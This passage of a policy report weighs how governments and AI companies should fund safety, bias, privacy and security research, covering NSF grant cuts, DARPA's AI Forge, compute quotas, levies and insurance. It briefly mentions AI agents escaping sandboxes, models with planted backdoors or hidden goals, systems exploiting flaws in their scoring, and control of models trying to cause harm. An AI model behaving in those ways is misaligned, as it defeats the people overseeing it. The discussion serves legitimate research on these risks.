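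Critics dispute both how the government made the cuts and why. House Democrats found that Cruz's staff had taken words like "biodiversity" as signs of political content. Scott Delaney, a Harvard epidemiologist and former lawyer who tracks the cancellations, told Miller and Zimmer that Congress has passed laws requiring the NSF to study particular topics. Researchers could not appeal the cuts to the agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the policy a "witch hunt in academia". Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, expected the order to have "massive influence" on companies already giving in to the administration, according to *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (Value the Markets). If she is right, companies will do less about racial and gender bias as the government stops funding research on it.

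The policy also undermines its own aim. An official who wants to know whether a chatbot favours one party, or one sex, needs the same tools as a fairness researcher: matched test cases, a measure of the difference and a check that the difference isn't due to chance. The finding that language models score women's résumés higher came from this kind of fairness research.

Federal work on bias has continued in a narrower form. In May 2026, NIST renamed its AI consortium and set up six working groups. One has "Bias Effects" in its name, but its stated topics are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, and its purpose is to help intelligence analysts use language models. The consortium may do useful work, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST has not published records of its meetings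 or achievements. NIST is still rewriting its guide to managing AI risks, and the White House has told it to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

Privacy research largely escaped the cuts. The NSF named diversity, environmental justice and misinformation as the subjects whose grants it would terminate. NIST published its guidelines on differential privacy in 2025, and in that year's AI Action Plan the administration asked for a portal to the National Secure Data Service, an NSF project for giving researchers controlled access to confidential federal data. An administration that wants more data for AI has a practical use for methods that make data safe to share. Privacy researchers still have to compete for fewer grants, however, and some related security projects lost their funding. Kelley and DiMolfetta, in *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes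 and STEM education*, list election security and the protection of computer-controlled machinery among the subjects affected.

### Whether the view neglects irreversible harms

Supporters of alignment research object that this view counts only harms already on record. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year would not occur in about 99 decades out of 100, so its absence from the record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the damage would also be permanent, nobody could correct the mistake of waiting to measure it.

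Gebru and her allies answer that such reasoning can justify almost any spending, because a large enough imagined loss outweighs every real one and nobody can check the probability. They also distrust the people who supply the estimates. Gebru and Émile Torres have criticised the movements that shaped AI safety, including effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarises the complaint as one of "ideological homogeneity" that shuts out other voices, and adds that AI safety researchers have broadened their field in response. The complaint is a good reason to include more kinds of people on funding panels, but it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

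A stronger part of the reply is that present harms can be permanent for the people who suffer them. Nobody can make a leaked medical record private again, and compensation won't restore the health of a woman who went a year without proper care. But a society can survive these losses, and the objection depends on that difference.

The best reply is that research can go wrong when it has no contact with the people it is meant to protect. Bo and colleagues point to explainable AI, where researchers built tools on the assumption that explanations would help people make better decisions. Later experiments found that explanations could make people trust a system too much and decide worse. Their survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics found broad agreement that studies with human subjects are valuable, though technical researchers tended to value them less. Most respondents were recruited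 through a single conference, so they may not be typical. Still, the lesson about explanations applies to alignment at least as much as to bias, because people will have to use whatever tools researchers build for overseeing AI.

The argument from present harms supports public funding for work on bias and privacy, but it doesn't show that alignment research or severe risks deserve little money. The choice between them is also less stark than either side tends to suggest. By FAS's count, about 85–90% of the NSF's AI money went to making systems more capable or applying them in other subjects, so the agency could have doubled its fairness research without taking anything from safety.

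## The case for security, reliability and broad basic research

Supporters of alignment and fairness research start with the people AI might harm, while defence officials usually start with what they want the country to be able to do. These officials argue that public money should pay for defences against attack and for AI that soldiers, hospitals and power companies can rely on. Many academic computer scientists also appeal to national strength, but they want governments to fund a wide range of basic AI research because nobody can predict which idea will matter next.

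### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The US AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, treats unreliability as an obstacle to using AI. According to Breaking Defense, the plan says that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan also names distrust of AI as one reason why healthcare has been slow to adopt it, according to the text reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank.

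The administration assigned DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, with US CAISI and the NSF as partners. It also asked the defence department to work with the departments of Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security and run hackathons where outsiders would test AI systems.

DARPA's AI Forge programme took most of a year to reach universities. In January 2026, officials held a workshop with eight frontier developers and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA then invited universities to respond by 22 June. Its guide for researchers, *AI Forge* (2026), justifies the spending on the grounds that military problems lack an "immediate commercial payoff", so companies neglect them.

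The programme is fairly small so far. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), by the programme's manager at DARPA, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project, plus computing time. DARPA told universities to expect "several" awards a year. Six awards at the cap would cost $9 million, a little more than the roughly $7 million that the NSF's computing directorate may have spent on interpretability in 2024, but AI Forge also has to cover control and robustness. By late August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, the programme had 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

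The commercial argument fits some of DARPA's research problems better than others. One problem is how to build a sandbox, a sealed environment that an AI agent can't escape. Any company that sells agents has a strong reason to solve that, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the plan but asked officials to include subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions among many AI agents.

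Other problems on DARPA's list seem less likely to attract private money. For example, DARPA wants methods for finding out why an agent failed after a long series of actions when the investigator can't look inside the model. Suppose an agent makes a small mistake early in a 90-step job and then orders the wrong engines. If the investigator knows what the record should have looked like at step 45, she can correct it there and let the agent continue. If the agent now orders the right engines, the mistake was in the first half; otherwise it was in the second. She could find the faulty step in about seven reruns by halving the range each time. Real agents are much harder to investigate, because they may act differently on every rerun and several small mistakes may combine.

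### Security at US CAISI and UK AISI

US CAISI mostly tests models. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what the models could do for an attacker.

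The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official description of CAISSI directs staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. They also look for backdoors in foreign models. The description mentions neither bias nor interpretability, though a tester who finds a backdoor by examining a model's internals would be doing interpretability research.

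Britain changed its institute's remit more explicitly. Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, and the government said then that the institute would not focus on bias. The government also created a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, according to its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The new label affected grants within three weeks, when DSIT opened a scheme for researchers with "clear, tangible security solutions".

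### How experts ranked security projects

An official who accepts the case for security still has to choose between security projects. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) tried to rank them. The work came mainly from RAND, a research institute, and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses.

They first interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Then 14 people attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. The researchers also counted existing efforts on each of the final 68 projects and calculated

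cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

If three teams already work on a problem, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit. This is a rough adjustment for additionality, because the researchers had no information on how good the existing teams were, but many grant schemes make no such adjustment.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
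| A national policy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access and do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| Security audits of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| A free library of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

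The first five projects ranked highest for importance, and the last two ranked highest for cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing, which protects data and models in a sealed part of a chip while the computer uses them, scored nearly five times as high on importance as the library. But the library was more than a hundred times as cost-effective because it would be much easier to set up.

The importance scores look more precise than they are. Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts. A project that ten people all rate 4 therefore scores 10. If four people rate a project 5 and six rate it 3, it scores 40.6, although its average rating is lower. With at most 14 people scoring, one expert changing a 5 to a 4 would lower a project's score by at least 6.4 points, enough to move the deterrence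 policy from first place to fifth.

Irregular, whose staff helped design the method, could profit from the results because it sells the kind of security testing and auditing that the paper recommends. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had outside reviewers check for its influence. The ranking is a useful list of ideas, but governments shouldn't allocate money by its exact order. Its top two items are actions for governments to take rather than research to fund.

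### The case for spreading money widely

Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* for the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America. They argue that the federal government should support many kinds of basic research, including alternatives to the methods behind today's chatbots, because nobody can know where the next breakthrough will come from and companies will neglect ideas that are hard to sell.

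Supporters of broad basic research cite reinforcement learning as their main historical example. In this method, a program tries different actions, receives a score for each and gradually favours the ones that score well. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing it. NSF programmes in robotics, cognitive science and AI funded Barto's work decades before companies built products on it. Stanford HAI, a research institute, likewise credits federal money with critical advances in deep learning and language processing.

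The example supports the argument more strongly than Taufer and colleagues suggest. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which is one of the main practical methods of alignment. An official in the 1990s who wanted to align chatbots could hardly have known to fund reinforcement learning. But the same method can teach a system to exploit flaws in its scoring, so this research helped create the problem as well as a partial solution.

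Successful examples can't show that undirected funding works better than the alternatives. A fair test would also count the grants that led nowhere. Supporters of directed programmes can cite successes too, such as the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which DARPA's predecessor funded. Taufer and colleagues also have an interest in the answer, since university researchers would receive much of the money.

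The argument for broad research depends heavily on how much it costs to test an idea. Suppose that one of 20 ideas will lead to a breakthrough and that an agency has $20 million. If each test costs $1 million, the agency can test them all and will find the right one. An official who puts all the money into one idea, and guesses three times as well as chance, will find it only 15% of the time. But if each test costs $10 million, spreading the money over all 20 ideas achieves nothing, while the same official can fund two and succeed about 30% of the time.

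Much of today's AI research is expensive. Taufer and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million to develop. They therefore want the government to provide shared computing as well as grants, through the National AI Research Resource and a similar Department of Energy programme. When they wrote, Congress had not fully authorised or funded either. Shared computing makes each idea cheaper to test, which strengthens the case for funding a broad range of research.

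### What each approach would do to the four fields

The security argument is strongest for interpretability. A commander who is responsible for a system's mistakes wants to know why it made them. DARPA made interpretability one of the three original parts of AI Forge.

Alignment research also benefits, under the name "control". DARPA defines control as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. It asks for work on training goals that fail to capture what people wanted, and on models that learn a goal in training but pursue it badly in a new situation. But DARPA wants this work for military missions, so alignment researchers may have to show how their work would help one.

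The effect on privacy is mixed. DARPA wants to stop agents from leaking information across classification levels, and confidential computing could protect both hospital records and a company's model parameters. However, a government interested in security mostly wants to protect secrets from its enemies. It has less reason to pay for methods that limit what the government itself can learn about citizens.

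Bias mitigation loses out under this approach. It is not among Gekker and colleagues' final 18 priorities, but they asked only about security, so the omission doesn't show that their experts think bias unimportant. DARPA's AI Forge guide doesn't list it among its challenges in interpretability and control either. Fairness researchers could reply that bias is often a reliability problem. For example, a voice system that misunderstands soldiers with strong regional accents is unreliable, whatever one thinks about equality. This argument works when biased errors hurt the user, but not for a hiring tool that finds the employer enough good staff while turning away equally good applicants from one group.

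The administration does want one kind of bias research. In the Action Plan, it told US CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

A broad programme of basic research would be open to all four fields. Taufer and colleagues list explaining a model's decisions, preventing attacks and aligning models with "American values and ethics" among the open basic questions. They also worry that models will reinforce biases in their training data and that companies will neglect privacy. But no field would have a guaranteed share, so each field's funding would depend on how many good proposals it attracted.

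### Whether a security label protects a budget

Researchers often hope that calling their work "security" will protect it when the government changes. The US AI safety institute's history offers some support for this hope. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but his administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called its survival a sign of bipartisan support.

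DARPA's record goes back further, to a large programme on explainable AI that it began in 2017 under Trump. In 2024, under Biden, it issued *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a call for research towards mathematical guarantees of what AI systems can do. AI Forge followed under Trump again. Individual programmes ended, but DARPA's interest in reliable AI lasted through two changes of president.

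US CAISI has survived, but without much money or stability. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director was out within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money, while others fear officials will alter or bury its findings to suit the industry.

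Figures from the National Science and Technology Council imply that Trump's 2026 budget request would have cut the defence department's AI research by about a quarter from its 2025 level, compared with about a third for the rest of the government. The NSF also cancelled some of its security work in 2025, along with research on diversity.

Britain hasn't really tested the idea. UK AISI's promised £120 million came from a new prime minister, but one from the same party.

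The security label therefore seems to protect institutions better than it protects particular research or the freedom to publish it. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why US CAISI had stopped releasing its test results. The centre has issued some guidance under its new name, including NIST advice on handling incidents during training and testing. Supporters can fairly reply that the centre might not exist without the change of name.

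Defence-funded research can still be open. GovSignals reports that AI Forge teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, so a hospital could use a tool that DARPA paid for. But lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign participants need extra approval, so fewer people can help.

### Whether broad funding neglects safety

Critics of broad funding think it favours capability research because that work is easier to publish. A researcher who raises a model's score on a well-known test from 71% to 76% has a clear result, while one who spends a year looking for hidden goals and finds none may have nothing to publish, even if the search was excellent. If reviewers judge applicants partly on their publications, capability researchers will win more grants, which will help them publish more and win further grants.

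The NSF's record fits this explanation. By FAS's count, trustworthy AI received only a small share of the agency's AI money, mostly in years when researchers could propose almost anything. Within that share, robustness received about three times as much as interpretability or fairness, perhaps because a robustness researcher can report how many attacks a model withstood. But the count doesn't show how many people applied in each field or how often they succeeded, so publishing may have little to do with this pattern. Many computer scientists may instead prefer to build things that work better.

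Supporters of broad funding can also question the division between safety and capabilities, since reinforcement learning turned out to belong to both. This is a good reason not to reject a project just because it could make models more capable, but a weaker reason to fund one that a large company would pay for.

Agencies could solve part of the problem by paying for good tests of safety. A team with a better way to find planted backdoors could then report its score as easily as a team with a faster model. Agencies could also reserve some of their money for safety and let researchers choose their methods, as UK AISI did with the Alignment Project. That would preserve much of the benefit of undirected research, because economists and physicists could still propose ideas that no official had thought of. Officials would still have to decide how much to reserve, and knowing that breakthroughs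 are unpredictable doesn't help them decide.

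## The case for making developers pay

Many countries make a factory pay to clean up its pollution, and some people would treat AI safety research the same way. Frontier developers create the risk and expect to profit from the technology behind it. They also have the models, the chips and many of the best researchers. On this view, taxpayers should not have to pay to make a company's product safe. Ramzanali (2026) adds in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that tax breaks already help fund the AI boom.

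Even if each company would fund too little safety research on its own, a government doesn't have to pay for it. It can require all the companies to pay at once, so that paying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. The main proposals differ mostly on who chooses the research and who does it, neither of which has to be the companies that pay.

### Voluntary grants to outside researchers

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the fund's £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that developers are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI wants outsiders to explore theories that would still be useful if today's methods stopped working.

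Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and other funders offered up to $10 million in 2026 for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns how many AI agents interact. In August, the developer Thinking Machines Lab announced grants of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). It pays in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. Credits can't pay a salary, and they probably cost the company less than their face value.

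These are small sums for the industry. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, OpenAI's grant would have covered about three hours of Anthropic's spending. Companies can give more when they want to. Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026).

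Companies can also stop giving, or give to outsiders while doing less themselves. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team's research on aligning superintelligent AI. That team's successor closed in February 2026, the month of the Alignment Project grant, according to TNW's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. TNW also questions whether OpenAI's fellowship for outside researchers can replace work inside the company. A company that gave away $7.5 million but cut $10 million from its own safety research would reduce total funding by $2.5 million.

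### A required share of computing

A government could instead require every frontier developer to devote part of its computing to safety. Bengio and colleagues proposed that a third of research budgets go to safety, but they did not draft a law to require it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a more specific plan, in which companies would use, for example, 25% of their computing for safety research that they publish, or donate that computing to outside safety nonprofits. At least 70% would go to serving customers, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety requirement would start at about 5% and rise once auditors had learned how to enforce it.

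Even a small donated share would be large compared with public funding. At that quarter's rate, one per cent of Anthropic's computing bill is about $220 million a year, about eleven times FAS's estimate for the NSF's dedicated programmes in trustworthy AI. But the AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with existential risk, so its plan would do little for research on bias or privacy unless Congress defined "safety" more broadly.

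The Institute for Progress prefers incentives that apply only when they are needed. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If companies began doing that research, the government would encourage them to move people and computing into safety research or into serving customers. This would cost companies little if the danger never appeared. However, some alignment research takes years, and a company that starts it only then may not finish in time.

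### Who should give up the computing

A company that has to do more safety research must find the computing for it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In his model, a company starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety research. The model covers the period from when AI can fully replace human programmers to when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, that period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

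Some of the risk accumulates each month a dangerous model is in use, and some comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. The knowledge gained from safety research reduces all later risk. If H is the total hazard over the period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39, and halving H would lower the chance to 50%.

A regulator wants to make H as small as possible without reducing the service customers would otherwise have received during the 18 months by more than 11.5%, or delaying any advance by more than a year. Gan values service by the square root of the computing behind it, so the first cuts in computing reduce service less than later ones. If customers lose 11.5% of the service, they keep 0.885², or 78%, of their computing. Their share falls from 45% to about 35%, and the share for safety rises from 5%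 to about 15%.

This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The regulator can lower it to 51% for the same loss of service by putting most of the extra safety research near the start, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer. If the chance starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

Taking the computing from capability research slows the company down, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. Each unit taken this way therefore removes 25% more hazard than a unit taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more computing, because a company that has finished its capability research can give them those chips. How much this second delay hurts customers depends on how many of the chips they could use.

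| Source of the extra safety computing | Service lost per unit moved | Hazard removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Customers are the cheaper source in the first case. Capability research is cheaper in the second, where chips built for training turn out to be badly suited to serving customers. Which source is cheaper changes at the point where customers can use 63.5% of the company's total computing after the period ends.

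The answer also depends on how computing is divided at the start. If capability research uses more than 64% of it, trimming research causes so little delay that research is the better source in either case. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow its capability research. But that 73% includes free users and some safety work, and the true research share could be below 64%. A government that accepts a much larger loss of service, above about 30%, should also take computing from research, because by then little is left to take from customers.

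Gan also assumes a rate at which extra service loses value to customers. If it loses value faster than the square root implies, cutting customers' computing hurts them more, and capability research becomes the better source of computing. Gan treats the rate as a choice about how to value service and doesn't estimate it.

The risk figures are much less reliable than the comparison between the two sources. Gan took the 75% from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continues, a plan with the same 11.5% limit leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, though the cheaper source hardly changes. The model has only one company, and the regulator can see and enforce how it uses every chip.

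The model contains no prices, so it can't show who would lose money. It does show that a rule aimed at developers may also burden their customers, who would get slower or scarcer service.

### A levy for an independent fund

Under a levy, companies pay and an outside body decides what to fund. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the experts who test the companies' models. Koivula and Tlaie want companies to set this up themselves, but a legislature could make the payment compulsory and extend it to research.

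Capital spending is a poor basis for the charge because a company that rents its chips does little of it. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A 0.05% charge on that full amount would raise about $26 million a year, but a charge on capital spending would exclude whatever part goes to rent.

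Ramzanali lists many alternatives, including taxes on data centres' electricity, on chips, on AI companies' revenue and on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Developers would find this tax hard to avoid, but universities buy some of the same chips, so it could also make research outside the companies more expensive.

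Safety research would also have to compete for the money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would tax tokens to pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Another bill would create a national AI fund and spend 5% of its value each year on cash payments to Americans and on services such as health care and education (*American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*). Supporters of safety research would probably need a law that reserves part of the revenue for it, since voters are likely to care more about housing.

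### Compulsory insurance

Insurers lose money when their customers cause accidents, so they sometimes fund research into preventing them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that governments should require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, because developers would otherwise buy too little cover. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $500 billion of damage, so it has little reason to insure against the other $400 billion.

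Trout favours a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a $10 billion accident. The mutual should expect to pay $800 million a year. A $100 million research programme that cuts the chance of an accident by a quarter would save it $200 million in the first year. One developer acting alone would save only $50 million, so it wouldn't fund the programme.

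Trout works for an AI insurance company, but he acknowledges that insurers have set prices too low to win customers, and that some have encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information. A single mutual insurer would have no competitors to undercut, though it would be owned by the companies it was supposed to discipline. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the insurance requirement through insurers they individually own, because they would in effect be insuring themselves.

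Common Dreams makes a more basic objection, that insurance assumes someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which isn't true of an existential catastrophe. The problem also arises with disasters far short of extinction. If the mutual's cover stops at $10 billion per accident, a $1 trillion disaster costs it no more than a $10 billion one, so it has no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Insurance therefore suits research on serious accidents that a society would survive. Trout's plan also leaves out routine risks, which would probably include most discrimination claims and data leaks.

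### What company money does to independence

OpenAI says its grant to the Alignment Project did not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects. The timing supports this. Business Today dates the announcement to 19 February 2026, one day before the British government announced the awards, and OpenAI says the money went to projects that experts had already vetted. However, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the fund from its launch, according to UK AISI, and each funder may apply its own scoring criteria. A donor with no formal say can also have influence if the people running a fund hope for another gift.

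Thinking Machines has more direct control over what it funds, since it runs its own grants and has published a list of subjects it finds promising. Many of them concern how to release open-weight models safely, which is part of its business. But the company calls the list incomplete, and it invites research on the worst that an open model could do after someone has tampered with it, the results of which could well embarrass the company.

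Other industries give good reason to worry. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. Medical research is a closer comparison. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checks on study quality did not explain the difference, so a careful reviewer may miss this kind of bias.

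Research funding seems to work better when donors don't choose the researchers. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, has studied air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, but it chooses its own projects. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine soot to early deaths. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis broadly confirmed their findings. A levy could work similarly. By contrast, a bill drafted by Anthropic could leave AI companies paying the salaries of the people who judge their models, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

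The right to publish needs separate protection, because a company that can veto a paper has a lot of power over the research even if it had no part in choosing it. A contract can let researchers publish without permission, perhaps after a short delay to let the company fix any security flaws they found. Public money does not guarantee this freedom either. Mint's *AI oversight* praises UK AISI for having no commercial conflicts of interest, but also reports that its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements. The institute still depends on companies for early access to their models.

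### Relabelling ordinary research as safety

Required spending gives companies a reason to call other work "safety". A company that must raise its safety share from 5% to 25% could do so just by relabeling existing capability research. Regulators would struggle to object, because much research, such as work on reinforcement learning, serves both safety and capability.

Companies' own records would not reliably show how much of their computing goes to safety. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool and does not assess it task by task. Its estimate that safety uses about 6% of its research computing is based on rough labels for one week.

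The AI Futures Project answers that regulators can require companies to publish the code and results of everything that counts towards the safety share, so they don't need to tell safety research from capability research. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would pay for it and then hand the results to its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that companies had published the work, apart from details the auditors had agreed to keep secret.

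Publication removes most of the gain from cheating, but companies might then keep their newest models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could make the research less useful, which is one reason it would start the quota at 5% and adjust the rules before raising it. Publication also can't stop a company from filling its quota with low-effort, pointless experiments. Donating the computing to outside nonprofits would be a better safeguard, since they have their own reasons to want good results.

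## What company safety research covers and what it leaves out

A government gains little by paying for research that a company would have done and published anyway. Companies write many of the best-known papers on alignment and interpretability, though supporters of public funding for this work say that companies neglect it. Paper counts by several groups of researchers suggest that companies publish a lot on how models behave and how they work internally, and much less on what happens once people start using them.

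### What three leading companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for titles containing safety terms. They kept 80 papers that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, sorted them into eleven areas, and considered what a company stood to gain from each.

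| Area | Papers | What a company might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | 31 | More helpful products |
| Interpretability of models' internals | 19 | Easier hiring; ideas for better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Customers in riskier industries |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little for now; fixes might make agents less useful |
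| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Fewer embarrassing leaks; easier compliance |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little; results might invite lawsuits or regulation |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Agents that cooperate better |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | A way to use models it can't fully trust |

Human feedback, interpretability, robustness and safety evaluations account for 69 of the 80 papers. Companies have good business reasons to work on all four, especially human feedback. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety method, but it also makes the product much more useful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on ready-to-use versions and do less work on speculative ones such as debate, which UK AISI studies.

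They thought three areas would progress slowly without outside money. One was model organisms, which are simple models that researchers train to misbehave to test whether safety methods catch the problem. A company that finds its methods don't work may have created evidence against itself in a future negligence case. Another was multi-agent safety, because when several companies' agents cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame. The last was safety by design, which would replace today's training methods with ones that allow stronger guarantees. It could take many years and might at first produce less capable systems.

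These forecasts have held up only partly. Anthropic has continued to build model organisms, and in 2025 it trained a model with a hidden goal and challenged teams of researchers to find it. Google DeepMind helped fund a call for multi-agent research in 2026. ARIA, a public funder, was already supporting safety by design, but has since moved its programme towards cybersecurity. So an official can't assume that a gap from 2024 is still open, because a company or another government may have filled it.

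Delaney and colleagues were more accurate about control, which means preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. They knew of only one paper, mainly from the non-profit Redwood Research, that used the term, and they predicted that companies would take up the subject if outsiders showed it was promising. By 2025, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had control on their research agendas.

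The 80 papers provide no information about bias research and very little about privacy, because neither was in scope. Even work on making a model forget personal data was excluded, because it has little to do with large-scale accidents.

### Companies compared with universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) did a broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then had a language model sort these into eight topics based on their titles and abstracts. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted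 as half a paper for OpenAI.

On this measure, the companies wrote 255 safety papers and the universities 438. Safety research made up about a sixth of the companies' papers and an eighth of the universities', so companies don't neglect safety as a whole. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models, while ethics and bias figured far more in the universities' research. Strauss and colleagues write that bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers", which is probably too strong. Their chart of paper counts leaves out any topic on which an institution had fewer than ten papers, so a company could have written several papers on bias that don't appear in it.

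They also searched for papers on risky uses of AI, such as medicine and finance, and on problems such as misinformation and flattery. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched. The companies wrote 9 papers on medicine and 8 on misinformation, while the universities wrote 53 on each, although the universities wrote only a little over twice as many papers overall. But the companies wrote 24 papers on false statements and coding errors, and the universities wrote 28. Relative to their total output, companies did about twice as much work as universities on these faults, which customers quickly notice.

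Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. But universities don't sell chatbots, and only 6% of their papers dealt with these subjects. This may be partly because outsiders can seldom see how people use a company's products. The search terms may also have missed some work. The medical ones included "hospital" and "clinician", so a paper that mentioned only "patients" might not have counted.

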